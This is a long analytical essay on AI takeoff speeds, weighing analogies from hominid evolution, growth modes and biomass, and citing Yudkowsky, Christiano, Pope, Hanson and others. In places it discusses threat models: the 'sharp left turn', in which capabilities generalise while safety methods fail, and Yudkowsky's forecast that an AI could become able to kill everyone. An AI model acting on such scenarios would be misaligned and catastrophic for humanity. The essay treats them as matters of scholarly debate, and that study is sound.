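Yudkowsky thinks most of the gain in human intelligence came from better organisation inside the brain, which fossils don't preserve. The size of an organ can change quickly when selection favours it, so if a bigger ape brain had been enough, human intelligence should have evolved much faster. He therefore warns against the common shorthand that "a brain three times larger took us from the forest to the Moon", and against inferring from it that a few times more computing power could do something similar for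 AI.

Yudkowsky does draw some indirect evidence from brain size. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 per cent instead of 20. If further thinking brought little advantage, the brain should shrink and leave the saved energy for the immune system or the muscles. Hominid brains grew instead, so better organisation must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper, for example, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total. Yudkowsky admits that the growth of hominid brains shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

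Perhaps the steps did become harder, but selection for intelligence grew strong enough to hide it. Evolutionary theory limits how much difficulty selection could have hidden. In a population of *N* individuals, a new mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With an advantage of 3 per cent and half a million individuals, the chance is 6 per cent and the spread takes 875 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06 per cent and the spread would take 87,500 generations, or some two million years. Brains could hardly have kept improving through such mutations. Yudkowsky allows an exception if hominids competed for the cleverest mates. A tiny gain in intelligence could then have brought a large gain in offspring,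 so a large reproductive advantage would not mean that the brain had improved much.

He also argues that if improvement had become steadily harder, other species should have caught up. Many animals are poisonous, for example, and no single species has far better poison than the rest. This argument is weaker because, as he notes himself, Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so at least one close competitor existed until fairly recently. Today's gap exists partly because the competitors died out.

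Luck is another possible explanation. If intelligence almost never evolves, only the inhabitants of very lucky planets can study how it happened, and they might mistake an improbable event for a likely one. Yudkowsky answers with an example about lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, when each lock takes more than five hours on average. The few who succeed tend to have opened their locks at roughly even intervals, whether a given lock normally takes ten hours or a hundred. By the same reasoning, the very improbable steps in the history of life should be far apart. Such a step is unlikely to have occurred in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens*, because that period is a short part of the Earth's history, though one could have occurred much earlier.

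Even if all of this is right, it describes a steady climb. Yudkowsky reads the growth of hominid brains as a straight line or a slightly steepening one. He forecasts a sudden advance for AI because a clever AI could redesign AI, while hominids could not redesign their own brains. He illustrates the effect with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in it led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the average had been slightly less than one, the reaction would have levelled off. A small share of the neutrons came late, and without that delay the same surplus would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. A tiny change in such a number can therefore turn a process that levels off into one that runs away. But we can't tell from hominid fossils whether AI research has such a number, or how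 close it is to one.

### Selecting for fitness and selecting for usefulness

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that humans became powerful abruptly but denied that AI has to. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, so even a slow takeoff would feel very fast to people living through it.

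His reply to the argument from chimpanzees goes like this:

1. Chimpanzees survive by skills that have little to do with technology, science or culture, and those are the skills that natural selection improved in them.
2. The two sets of skills overlap only a little. Some fairly simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at culture, without selection ever favouring those changes.
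3. Culture is enormously useful to a group over many generations, but an individual gains little by passing on what it knows. Selection works mainly on individuals and can't look ahead.
4. When the human way of life changed, these abilities began to pay. Human power then shot up on a scale that selection had not been improving before.
5. AI developers select for usefulness from the start. They will adopt changes that make AI more useful while their systems are still weak, so usefulness should rise more smoothly than human power did.

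If a carmaker spent twenty years improving fuel economy and then decided to go racing, its cars' top speed might leap in a year, but this would tell us very little about how fast a racing team improves. Christiano held his conclusion with some caution, giving a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

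In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo tested this reply by asking whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He put the probability of a yes at 50 per cent for the first question and 30 per cent for the second. If the reply needs both to be true and they are independent, it has a 15 per cent chance of being right. But Ngo called his numbers very rough and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

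On the first question, he considered three possible reasons why other animals have so little culture and estimated how likely each was to be the main one. He gave 45 per cent to selection not having favoured culture directly, which is the only one of the three that supports Christiano. The other two were that culture is not much use until a species is already clever and sociable (40 per cent) and that it is too complex for simpler minds to acquire (15 per cent).

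The first has some mathematical support, similar to that in the simple model of culture described earlier. Raising the accuracy of copying from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the number of generations a skill can be expected to last, and raising it from 95 to 97.5 per cent doubles it again. So even someone who had bred apes for culture all along would have seen the results come suddenly at the end.

Ngo also doubts that the weak individual benefits of teaching explain much. Animals evolved other kinds of altruism, often by starting with relatives, so teaching could have started the same way. But he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection, which nobody has tried, could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

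On the second question, he looked at AI's own history. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critical study of early neural networks, in 1969, much of the field dismissed the approach that now dominates it. Such an oversight could matter more as computers improve, because an idea that makes extra computing power more productive will produce a bigger jump if it is discovered late, on much larger machines. Developers also now choose a goal and a training method, and training determines most of what goes on inside an AI system. If they reward the tasks that are easiest to measure and hope other abilities follow, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text, those other abilities could change abruptly while the measured one improves smoothly, as Christiano says happened with apes.

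That last possibility seems to me a stronger objection to Christiano's argument than the example of *Perceptrons*. His argument requires developers to keep whatever makes their systems more useful, not to find every simple improvement. Even a clumsy search can keep useful changes, and new methods often work badly at first and improve by degrees. But his argument also requires usefulness to be what training improves, and that is only partly true. In Christiano's favour, Ngo adds that a wild animal has to do everything for itself, whereas people can fill in for whatever an AI system lacks. A system with large gaps can therefore still be worth paying for.

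Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's essay in September 2021, before the two discussed it live. In the transcript, they disagree about why chimpanzees are useless at technology. Christiano says they were never selected to be useful, while Yudkowsky says their minds are not general enough. Yudkowsky argues that selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals gave humans a brain that could later design a nuclear power station, even though nothing had selected for that ability. Since evolution can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, he concludes that a fairly small change to an ape's brain can open up many fields at once. If such changes exist for brains, AI researchers may come across one too, whatever they are selecting for.

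He also rejects the idea that a nearly finished technology has nearly the full effect. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design but far less than 10 per cent of the human impact on the world. Similarly, no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions the year before Bitcoin appeared. He thinks Christiano treats smooth progress as the default, finds reasons to set aside the human case, then returns to that default without having justified it.

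The point about generality is a good one, and selection pressure alone doesn't answer it. Culture might answer it, since the people who built power stations had the same kind of brain as people who chipped flint. Yudkowsky grants that knowledge had to accumulate first, but holds that the brain had to be general enough to use it. He also grants that selecting for generality should change the curve somewhat. GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and Atari games, already seemed to him broader than an animal at a comparable stage, though in a shallow way.

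Since then developers have sold language models for programming, translation and much else without first building anything like a complete human mind. This fits Christiano's view that partial ability brings partial usefulness, and it suggests that the shallow route goes further than Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky never denied that forerunners could make money. He predicted that the economy would keep growing at an ordinary rate, partly because regulations would hold weaker systems back, until an AI became able to kill everyone. Christiano predicted a few years of extraordinary growth first. World output has not yet doubled in four years, but both men would have expected that without AGI, so their larger disagreement remains open.

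### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares, who ran the institute where Yudkowsky works, coined the term "sharp left turn" for a moment when an AI's abilities spread rapidly to many new fields but the methods that kept its behaviour safe do not. The claim about speed relies on a parallel with evolution. Evolution improved animals slowly through their genes for hundreds of millions of years, then produced humans, who could learn and invent so quickly that their abilities grew much faster than their genes changed. Similarly, the argument goes, training might slowly produce an AI that then gains abilities much faster than training can add them.

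Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human jump had a cause that AI development doesn't share. An animal learns all its life, but it passes on its genes and almost nothing it has learned. Pope assumes that a brain changes at least twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion small updates over a 20-year generation, compared with a single round of natural selection. Culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, he calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

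On this account, brains improved gradually, and a bottleneck disappeared. AI developers never had that bottleneck, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, rather than training millions of tiny systems for a lifetime each, deleting them, and keeping only a slight adjustment to the design. Researchers have tried methods in which one learning process shapes another, but these used perhaps 10 to 40 times more computing in the inner process than in the outer one, far less than a billion times. Later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner learning. Pope concludes that AI research has no hidden billionfold reserve of this kind.

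His figures are only illustrative. One update in a brain and one round of selection across a whole population are not comparable units, and his figure of one part in 10,000 is a guess. If only one part in a billion survived, culture would be about as slow as evolution. The mechanism is still convincing because it fits the long delay between large brains and farming.

AI has a smaller version of the bottleneck, because what a deployed system learns on a job is easily lost. If developers could reliably feed the lessons from millions of sessions back into the model, it could improve faster than it does now. But they already save and reuse much of this material, and each new leading model uses several times more computing power than the last. Pope points out that even perfect reuse of all earlier training would therefore add much less than culture added to evolution.

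Human power seems to have jumped at least twice, which is a difficulty for the human half of his account. One jump came with what archaeologists call behavioural modernity, the appearance of art, ornaments, more varied tools and long-distance exchange, often dated to between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. Another came with farming. If culture removed one bottleneck once, it is unclear why the rate of change increased again tens of thousands of years later, in people with the same brains.

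A defender of Pope can question whether the first jump was sudden. Pigments, beads and fine stone tools appear at scattered African sites long before the supposed revolution, so many archaeologists see a slow and patchy build-up. The jump that came with farming is harder to dispute. Pope can accept it, because farming brought far more people together to share and build on knowledge. But farming began long after people could pass on knowledge, so that ability was not enough by itself. Accumulated knowledge can reach later thresholds that set off further jumps.

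In 2013, Yudkowsky weighed the idea, which Vinding later defended, that the step into culture can happen only once. He suggested that humans may be only 1 per cent of the way across that threshold. He noted that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had, which would be odd if the important step were already over. AI systems that share skills by copying could make similar later jumps, even though their training never had the bottleneck that Pope describes.

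Pope describes two ways a fast takeoff could still happen. AI systems could speed up the research that improves AI, or they could gather new training data for themselves much faster than human scientists do. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, because neither would release a learning process many thousands of times faster than anything before it. He also expects each jump in ability to stay within the fields that the new data cover. Developers can study weak versions of both on current systems, which nobody could do with culture before it arrived.

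### Steady averages and sudden gains in AI

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind's safety team, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. It supports this with AI's own record, which had not looked that discontinuous so far. Progress could still be very fast under this assumption, because the inputs themselves could increase sharply if AI took over much of the research. The team has a practical reason to want continuity, because its plan involves testing safeguards on each generation of AI before the next one arrives, and a single enormous jump would defeat the plan.

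GPT-4 had provided some support for this view before the team wrote. Pope quotes OpenAI's report that the company predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from smaller models that used between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The qualifier "some aspects" is important, because a company can predict a model's average error in guessing text without knowing which new tasks the model will be able to do.

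The research group Epoch AI tracks general ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, so it can compare models that took different ones. These are the index's values for four leading models, as Epoch gives them in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), with the rates worked out from them:

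| Model | Date | Index | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Epoch finds that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at 14 or 15 points a year. Even with this acceleration, no single model stands far above the trend. At Epoch's pace, the index should have risen from 150 to about 165 or 166 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. It reached 167, which puts GPT-6 Astra one or two months ahead of the trend.

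Pope notes that each leading model used geometrically more computing power than the one before, so the steady gains on the index came from rapidly growing inputs. Yudkowsky's hominids needed no such growth, which is a reason to doubt that his curve carries over to AI. But the index is a statistical scale, not a natural quantity like brain volume, and nobody knows whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as large in practice as a rise from 130 to 140.

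Single tests can look completely different. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By early September, the best comparable score was 62.7 per cent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That score was achieved on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

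A gain from almost nothing to most of the way in six months looks like a discontinuity. But tests of this kind often follow an S-shaped curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *C* the model's ability, *D* the difficulty of the test, and *a* a measure of how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. If *C* rises at a steady rate, the odds of success multiply by the same factor each month. The score stays near zero for a long time, climbs steeply through the middle, and flattens near the top.

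ARC-AGI-3 fits this surprisingly well if we treat its score as a success rate, which is only roughly correct. A score of 0.50 per cent means odds of 1 to 199. In late July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent, or about 1 to 2.3, and GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 per cent is about 1.7 to 1. The odds therefore rose about 86-fold in four months and then almost fourfold in six weeks, which is close to tripling every month in both periods. Three scores from two companies can't establish a law, but they show that the leap is compatible with steady improvement, most of which the test could not register. If the odds had also been tripling before March, the January score would have been about 0.06 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

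This is only mildly comforting for anyone trying to prepare. At that rate, a score rises from 10 per cent to 50 per cent in two months, so a government or company that waited for clear signs of ability would have had only that long to act.

The same foundation also reported a result that fits Yudkowsky's picture better. On the day it scored 62.7 per cent, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which used features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view. Only the software around the model had changed. Measured in odds, that change raised the score more than six months of new models had, although odds are a poor guide so close to a perfect score. A modest addition to a finished system can sometimes bring out a great deal of existing ability, at least on one kind of task.

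An average can hide sudden gains on individual tasks. Suppose an index covers twenty tasks, and every three months AI goes from failing at one of them to mastering it within a few weeks. The average rises almost steadily, by five points a quarter, for five years. A translator or programmer whose work is one of the twenty tasks would see no progress on it for years, and then see AI master it within weeks.

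Hominid brains would also have produced a smooth graph until human power took off, so a smooth index can't rule out the kind of jump Yudkowsky expects. The average doesn't reflect that some skills make others possible. Copying reliably from one's elders was one ability among many, so an average over everything a hominid could do would barely have moved as it improved. AI research is the most obvious candidate for such a skill today, because an AI that became good at it could speed up progress on the other nineteen tasks.

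## How large a change the comparison implies

People who think AI will matter as much as the arrival of humans rarely say how they are measuring importance. An ecologist could look at what humans did to other animals, an economist at the growth of output, and an evolutionary biologist at how living things pass on information.

### Mammals by weight

In *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (2018), Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated how much carbon each group of living things contains. Wild animals make up very little of the total for mammals:

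| Group | Carbon (billion tonnes) | Share of all mammals (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock, mostly cattle and pigs | 0.10 | 60 |
| Humans | 0.06 | 36 |
| Wild mammals, on land and at sea | 0.007 | 4 |

Wild mammals together now weigh about a sixth of what they did before humans spread. All mammals together weigh about four times as much as they did then, because people keep so much livestock. The figure for wild mammals is rough because the mass of small animals such as mice has to be estimated, but even with a large error, wild mammals would still weigh far less than cattle.

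The losses began early, with about half of land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms dying out between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. Australia and the Americas, where humans arrived late, lost most of their large mammals, while Africa, where the animals had evolved alongside humans, lost far fewer. Researchers still argue about how much a changing climate contributed, especially in North America. The human role is clearer in New Zealand, where Polynesian settlers arrived around 1300 and within about two centuries wiped out the moa, flightless birds that could weigh over 200 kilograms.

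Humans are a tiny part of life on Earth by other ecological measures, such as biomass. They account for about 0.01% of the carbon in living things, while plants account for about 80%. The arrival of humans was a catastrophe for large animals that they hunted for food or competed with for land, but it affected most bacteria much less.

AI has no body to feed, so the human share in the table has no obvious equivalent for AI. The livestock figure is more useful. Cattle and pigs outweigh people because people want them, and people decide where the animals live and when they die. The table therefore reflects who controls the land more than who is numerous. For AI to cause a change of the same size, AI systems rather than people would have to decide what most farms, factories and power stations produce, and the table doesn't show whether that will happen.

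### Doubling times

When most of those large animals died out, the human economy was tiny, with at most a few million people living close to subsistence. Measured by output, the big changes came much later. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised several times in 2000, described two million years of economic history as a series of growth modes. A growth mode is a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. His preferred model has three of them, and he added the earlier growth of animal brains for reference:

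| What grew | Doubling time | Times faster than the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The largest animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Foraging economy | 224,000 years | 152 |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 246 |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 144 |

If another growth mode followed and the pattern held, the economy would double 144 to 246 times faster than it does under industry. Its doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower rate, the economy would grow about seven millionfold in a year. Human populations and crops can't multiply nearly that fast, so almost all of the growth would have to consist of machines making things with other machines.

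The result depends heavily on how Hanson joins one mode to the next. If *x* is the output of the old economy and *y* that of the new one, his preferred formula for the total is

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

This is ordinary addition when *a* equals one. A larger *a* makes the switch between modes sharper, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. The best fit is 2.4 for the start of farming, which competed with foraging for land, and 0.094 for the start of industry, which worked alongside farming.

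Hanson also tried plain addition with four modes, which fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. The doubling times are then 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years, and the next one could be anything from about three weeks to four years. Christiano counted a four-year doubling as a slow takeoff. Between them, the two formulas therefore allow the economy's next doubling time to be anything from less than a fortnight to four years.

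When Hanson gave both models only the data up to 1900, the four-mode model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the following century. It actually grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry 40 years later than it did when given all the data.

Hanson's own forecast has also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message to a mailing list, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, gives a month or less.

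The figure of 6.3 years is also a projection. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he expected the doubling time to shorten as industry finished replacing the older economy, with the new part overtaking the old around 2020. So far it has lengthened instead. According to the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that was taking longer still. If we use 15 years for industry, it grows only about 60 times faster than farming did, and another speedup of the same size gives a doubling time of three months. Using 20 years gives more than five months.

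The oldest figures in the series are even less certain. Hanson took most of his numbers from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had estimated early output from population by assuming that income per person hardly changed. In *WEEK 2* of a graduate course, DeLong (2026) still introduces his long-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson used just two population estimates: ten thousand people about two million years ago and half a million about 750,000 years ago. The geneticists he relied on could not rule out steady growth between those dates, but they had not shown that it occurred. The doubling time for foraging is therefore little more than the slope of a line through a few uncertain points.

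Even with perfect data, two transitions would be a very small sample. If the next step comes from the same distribution as the last two, as Hanson assumes, it has a one in three chance of falling between them, because each of the three steps is equally likely to be the middle one. His range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks would therefore probably be wrong even if the pattern were real. The timing is even harder to predict. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings another way moves the date to 2067 or 2075.

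The two measured transitions, to farming and to industry, also show that growth can speed up enormously without any new kind of intelligence, since people with the same brains as foragers invented both. Hanson's table includes the arrival of humans only through the growth of animal brains, which he admits isn't directly comparable with economic output. Anyone who forecasts that AI will cause the next acceleration therefore has to explain how it would.

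Economists do have a candidate mechanism. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay from Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), growth speeds up as the economy gets larger instead of in separate steps. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. A simple curve of this type reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and called their paper *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Hanson's best fit of such a curve to world output reached infinity in 2004. The curves failed because richer parents began to have fewer children, so more food no longer meant more people.

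AI could restore the loop if machines could do the work of people, because companies can build more machines whenever that is profitable. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* mentions this possibility but concludes that it is unclear how much weight past trends deserve. Hanson cites formal models in which such an economy doubles in about a year, or much less. This argument is better than the one from ratios because people can check its parts, such as how long a machine takes to build and how much of a worker's job it can do. One commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a detailed model of long-run growth, thought the historical data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to an ordinary debate.

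### A new way to inherit

Biologists have a category for changes that reorganised life itself. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight, including the first chromosomes, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, multicellular bodies and insect colonies. The last is the step from primate societies to human ones with language. Three features recur in the list, although not every transition has all of them:

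- Things that could once reproduce alone can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The ancestors of mitochondria, which supply energy in our cells, were free-living bacteria.
- The parts specialise, as cells do in a liver or an eye.
- Information passes from one generation to the next in a new way.

AI fits the last of these best, because a copy of an AI system inherits what the original learned as well as its design. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, compares an AI system's code to genes and the text and tools it produces to culture. Human genes change slowly, but developers can rewrite an AI system's code at any time. Computers could copy files perfectly long before modern AI, but it is new that the copied information can itself carry out tasks and produce more information.

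Specialisation is less clear. Genewein and colleagues note that the members of today's AI groups are often the same general model with different instructions, and that such groups gain mostly from working in parallel. AI does not yet have the remaining feature, because people can still raise children without AI and AI systems never had an independent life to give up. The mixed society of people and agents that Evans and colleagues expect would come closer to having it only if people became unable to live outside that society.

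Language was a doubtful fit too, since people did not become parts of a larger body when they began to speak. If a new way of passing on information was enough to qualify language, AI has a reasonable claim to be the ninth transition. But counting as a transition doesn't show how large a change is. James Miles points out in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024) that the other seven transitions affected anything from thousands to billions of species, while language involved only one. Transitions can also take a very long time to have much effect. About a billion years passed between the first cells with a nucleus and the first animals.

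Miles thinks the eighth transition was the last. He argues that once language and culture let people live in huge groups, natural selection no longer favoured cleverer individuals, so no species anywhere will naturally become more intelligent than humans. Even if he is right about natural selection, engineers can still select for ability.

### Waiting for the results

Intelligence may also achieve less than the comparison suggests, because much of the work of changing the world is not thinking. If a new drug takes one year of developing ideas and nine years of trials, a machine that had the ideas instantly would save only one year of the ten. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012, after building a powerful enough particle collider.

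A better reasoner can still save time by choosing better experiments. Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, modelled how much. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, simulated researchers who test ideas one at a time, some of which work and some of which don't. With probability *β* a researcher picks the best idea available, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas work, the chance that the next test succeeds is

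*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

Luuk gives an ordinary reasoner a *β* of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. If half of the ideas work, their chances of success are 55 and 95 per cent, so the superintelligent reasoner is about 1.7 times as fast. If hardly any ideas work, the chances approach 10 and 90 per cent, and it is almost nine times as fast, which is the upper limit with these values of *β*.

He then ran six kinds of search a hundred times each. A test takes one unit of time in the digital cases and 100 in the physical ones:

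| Search | Ordinary reasoner | Better reasoner | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already in hand, no added dead ends | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| The same, with three dead ends for each real idea | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little known, nine dead ends for each real idea | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with compulsory approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, little known, nine dead ends for each real idea | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
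| The same, with compulsory approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The 1.8-times case is the lowest of the six. The researchers start with 70 per cent of the knowledge they need, and guessing works fairly well, so the better reasoner has few mistakes to avoid. Luuk argues that this creates a dilemma for people who expect a very fast takeoff. Intelligence brings a large speed-up only on problems with many dead ends, and in physical research those problems also need slow tests.

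His results are less reassuring when expressed in months and years. If each physical test took a month, the ordinary reasoner would need more than seven years and the better one less than ten months. If most research sped up that much, the world would change a great deal.

The limit of nine also depends on the two levels of ability Luuk chose, since it is 0.9 divided by 0.1. When he compared the better reasoner with one that almost always guessed, the limit rose to 1,000 and the actual speed-up in physical research to 82. Nobody knows which numbers would describe a chimpanzee, a person or a future AI. Both reasoners search the same list of ideas and end up with about the same discoveries. This leaves out much of what separated humans from chimpanzees, who would not have discovered antibiotics even with more time.

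Luuk calls the fixed length of a test his model's strongest assumption, and grants that better instruments could shorten later tests. This has often happened; the first human genome took about 13 years to sequence, and a laboratory can now sequence one in about a day. But he argues that someone still has to develop and check each new instrument, and that running more experiments at once doesn't make any one of them finish sooner. Both points are true, but they limit how quickly the change can begin more than how large it can become.

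Energy sets a firmer limit on Hanson's fastest forecasts. People use roughly 20 trillion watts, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 174,000 trillion, about 13 doublings more. If energy use doubled every 2.3 weeks along with the economy, it would equal all of that sunlight in about seven months. If it doubled every four years, it would take about half a century. Output can grow faster than energy use, for example when software improves, but doubling every 2.3 weeks means a seven-millionfold increase in a year, which would require extraordinary improvements of that kind. Hanson himself expected an economy in a faster growth mode to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

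### Many researchers and few laboratories

Genewein and colleagues accept that a superintelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful. No signal can travel faster than light, and erasing a bit of information always uses some energy. Building things takes time, as do experiments on systems that nobody can simulate accurately enough, such as organisms, economies or the weather. But they add that we can learn little from these limits about any particular task. A computer will probably never play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games, but it can still beat every human. Similarly, nobody can work out from physics alone whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

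Their case for a large change rests mainly on the number of researchers. They estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing a task needs to about a third. Together, these make about 11-fold growth a year, which they round down to ten. At that rate, someone who can run one copy of an AI system today could run ten billion in ten years.

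Spending can't keep growing that fast for that long. Starting from $100 billion, it would reach more than $900 trillion in ten years, several times what the world now produces in a year. Genewein and colleagues allow for this, and still expect the cost of a given task to fall fourfold a year if spending doesn't grow at all. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would then cost about $244,000 after six years and less than $1,000 after ten. If they are right, today's AI could cause a large change by becoming cheaper, without becoming more intelligent.

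They use the same reasoning to answer the objection that research gets harder. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that keeping computer chips improving at a steady rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many more people would take decades. If AI systems could do the work, and the number a company could afford to run grew tenfold a year, the company could run 18 times as many after about 15 months.

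This answer works only for the thinking part of research, as Genewein and colleagues concede. Eighteen times as many artificial chemists would still have to share the same laboratories until somebody built more. They also list other obstacles that could slow or stop progress:

- Developers may run out of good human text to train on, and money, chips or electricity may not keep up with demand.
- Today's neural networks may be the wrong design for going much further.
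- AI trained on human ideas may be poor at forming new ones. A model trained only on what people knew before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity. If new concepts need testing against the physical world, AI could improve only as fast as experimental science.
- People may be unable to judge work that is better than their own, which would leave developers without a reliable signal for further training.
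- Governments or the public may decide to slow AI down, perhaps after an accident.

They have a possible answer to each of these, such as training on simulations or using AI to check AI, but they treat them all as open questions. Their definition of superintelligence still sets a high standard. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. A machine that met this standard could do in a year what a whole research field does in a decade. That is a far smaller change than the economy doubling every two weeks. The standard covers results as well as thinking, so a system held up by slow experiments would not meet it.

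Genewein and colleagues doubt that the change would come in a single step. They think a series of large changes is more likely, as AI speeds up one area of science or technology after another. Human history was similarly uneven. Large animals disappeared while people still had stone tools, and most of Australia's were gone by 10,000 BC. Output per person hardly rose until industrialization, and most of the livestock in the table at the start of this section came later still.

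## What can and cannot be predicted about a more intelligent agent

Estimates of what a superintelligence could do assume that people can forecast something about a mind better than their own, which Vinge doubted. In the 1960s he published a story about a chimpanzee with a computer-boosted mind, and later tried to write one about a human with the same advantage. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected the attempt in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down at greater-than-human intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, the online reference work that Yudkowsky helped to found, opens with the passage in which he says so. By 1993 Vinge was arguing that people would have to discard their existing models of the future once such minds began to act. He could offer only an analogy, the rise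 of humankind, for what would happen a month or two later.

A chimpanzee watching early humans could not have foreseen farming or spaceflight, and the usual version of this analogy concludes that people can't foresee what a superintelligence will do. The chimpanzee's failure is weak evidence that greater intelligence makes an agent hard to predict, because a chimpanzee can't forecast the next century of anything, including the weather and the fortunes of other chimpanzees. No human alive 100,000 years ago could have foreseen spaceflight either, even with a brain much like ours, because the knowledge behind it did not exist yet.

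"Unpredictable" can also mean that we can't foresee an agent's particular moves, the outcome it will bring about, or the concepts it will use. A passenger in a strange city can't predict which streets the taxi driver will take, but can predict that the taxi will reach the station. Someone from 1700 who overheard two doctors discussing a virus would lack the concept. Chimpanzees can't foresee any of the three when dealing with humans, but people facing a superintelligence might be able to foresee at least one.

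### Forecasting the winner but not the moves

Chess separates moves from outcomes cleanly. On the Elo scale, a player with a rating advantage of *d* points has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. With no advantage the expected score is 0.5. With 200 points it is about 0.76, and with 400 points it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A spectator who knows only the two ratings can therefore name the likely winner. Over a longer contest the forecast becomes safer still: if there are no draws, a player with a 400-point advantage fails to win a ten-game match only about once in a thousand matches.

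The same spectator may be very bad at predicting the favourite's moves. Even if he guessed each one correctly half the time, which would be impressive for an amateur, his chance of guessing all 40 in a game would be about one in a trillion.

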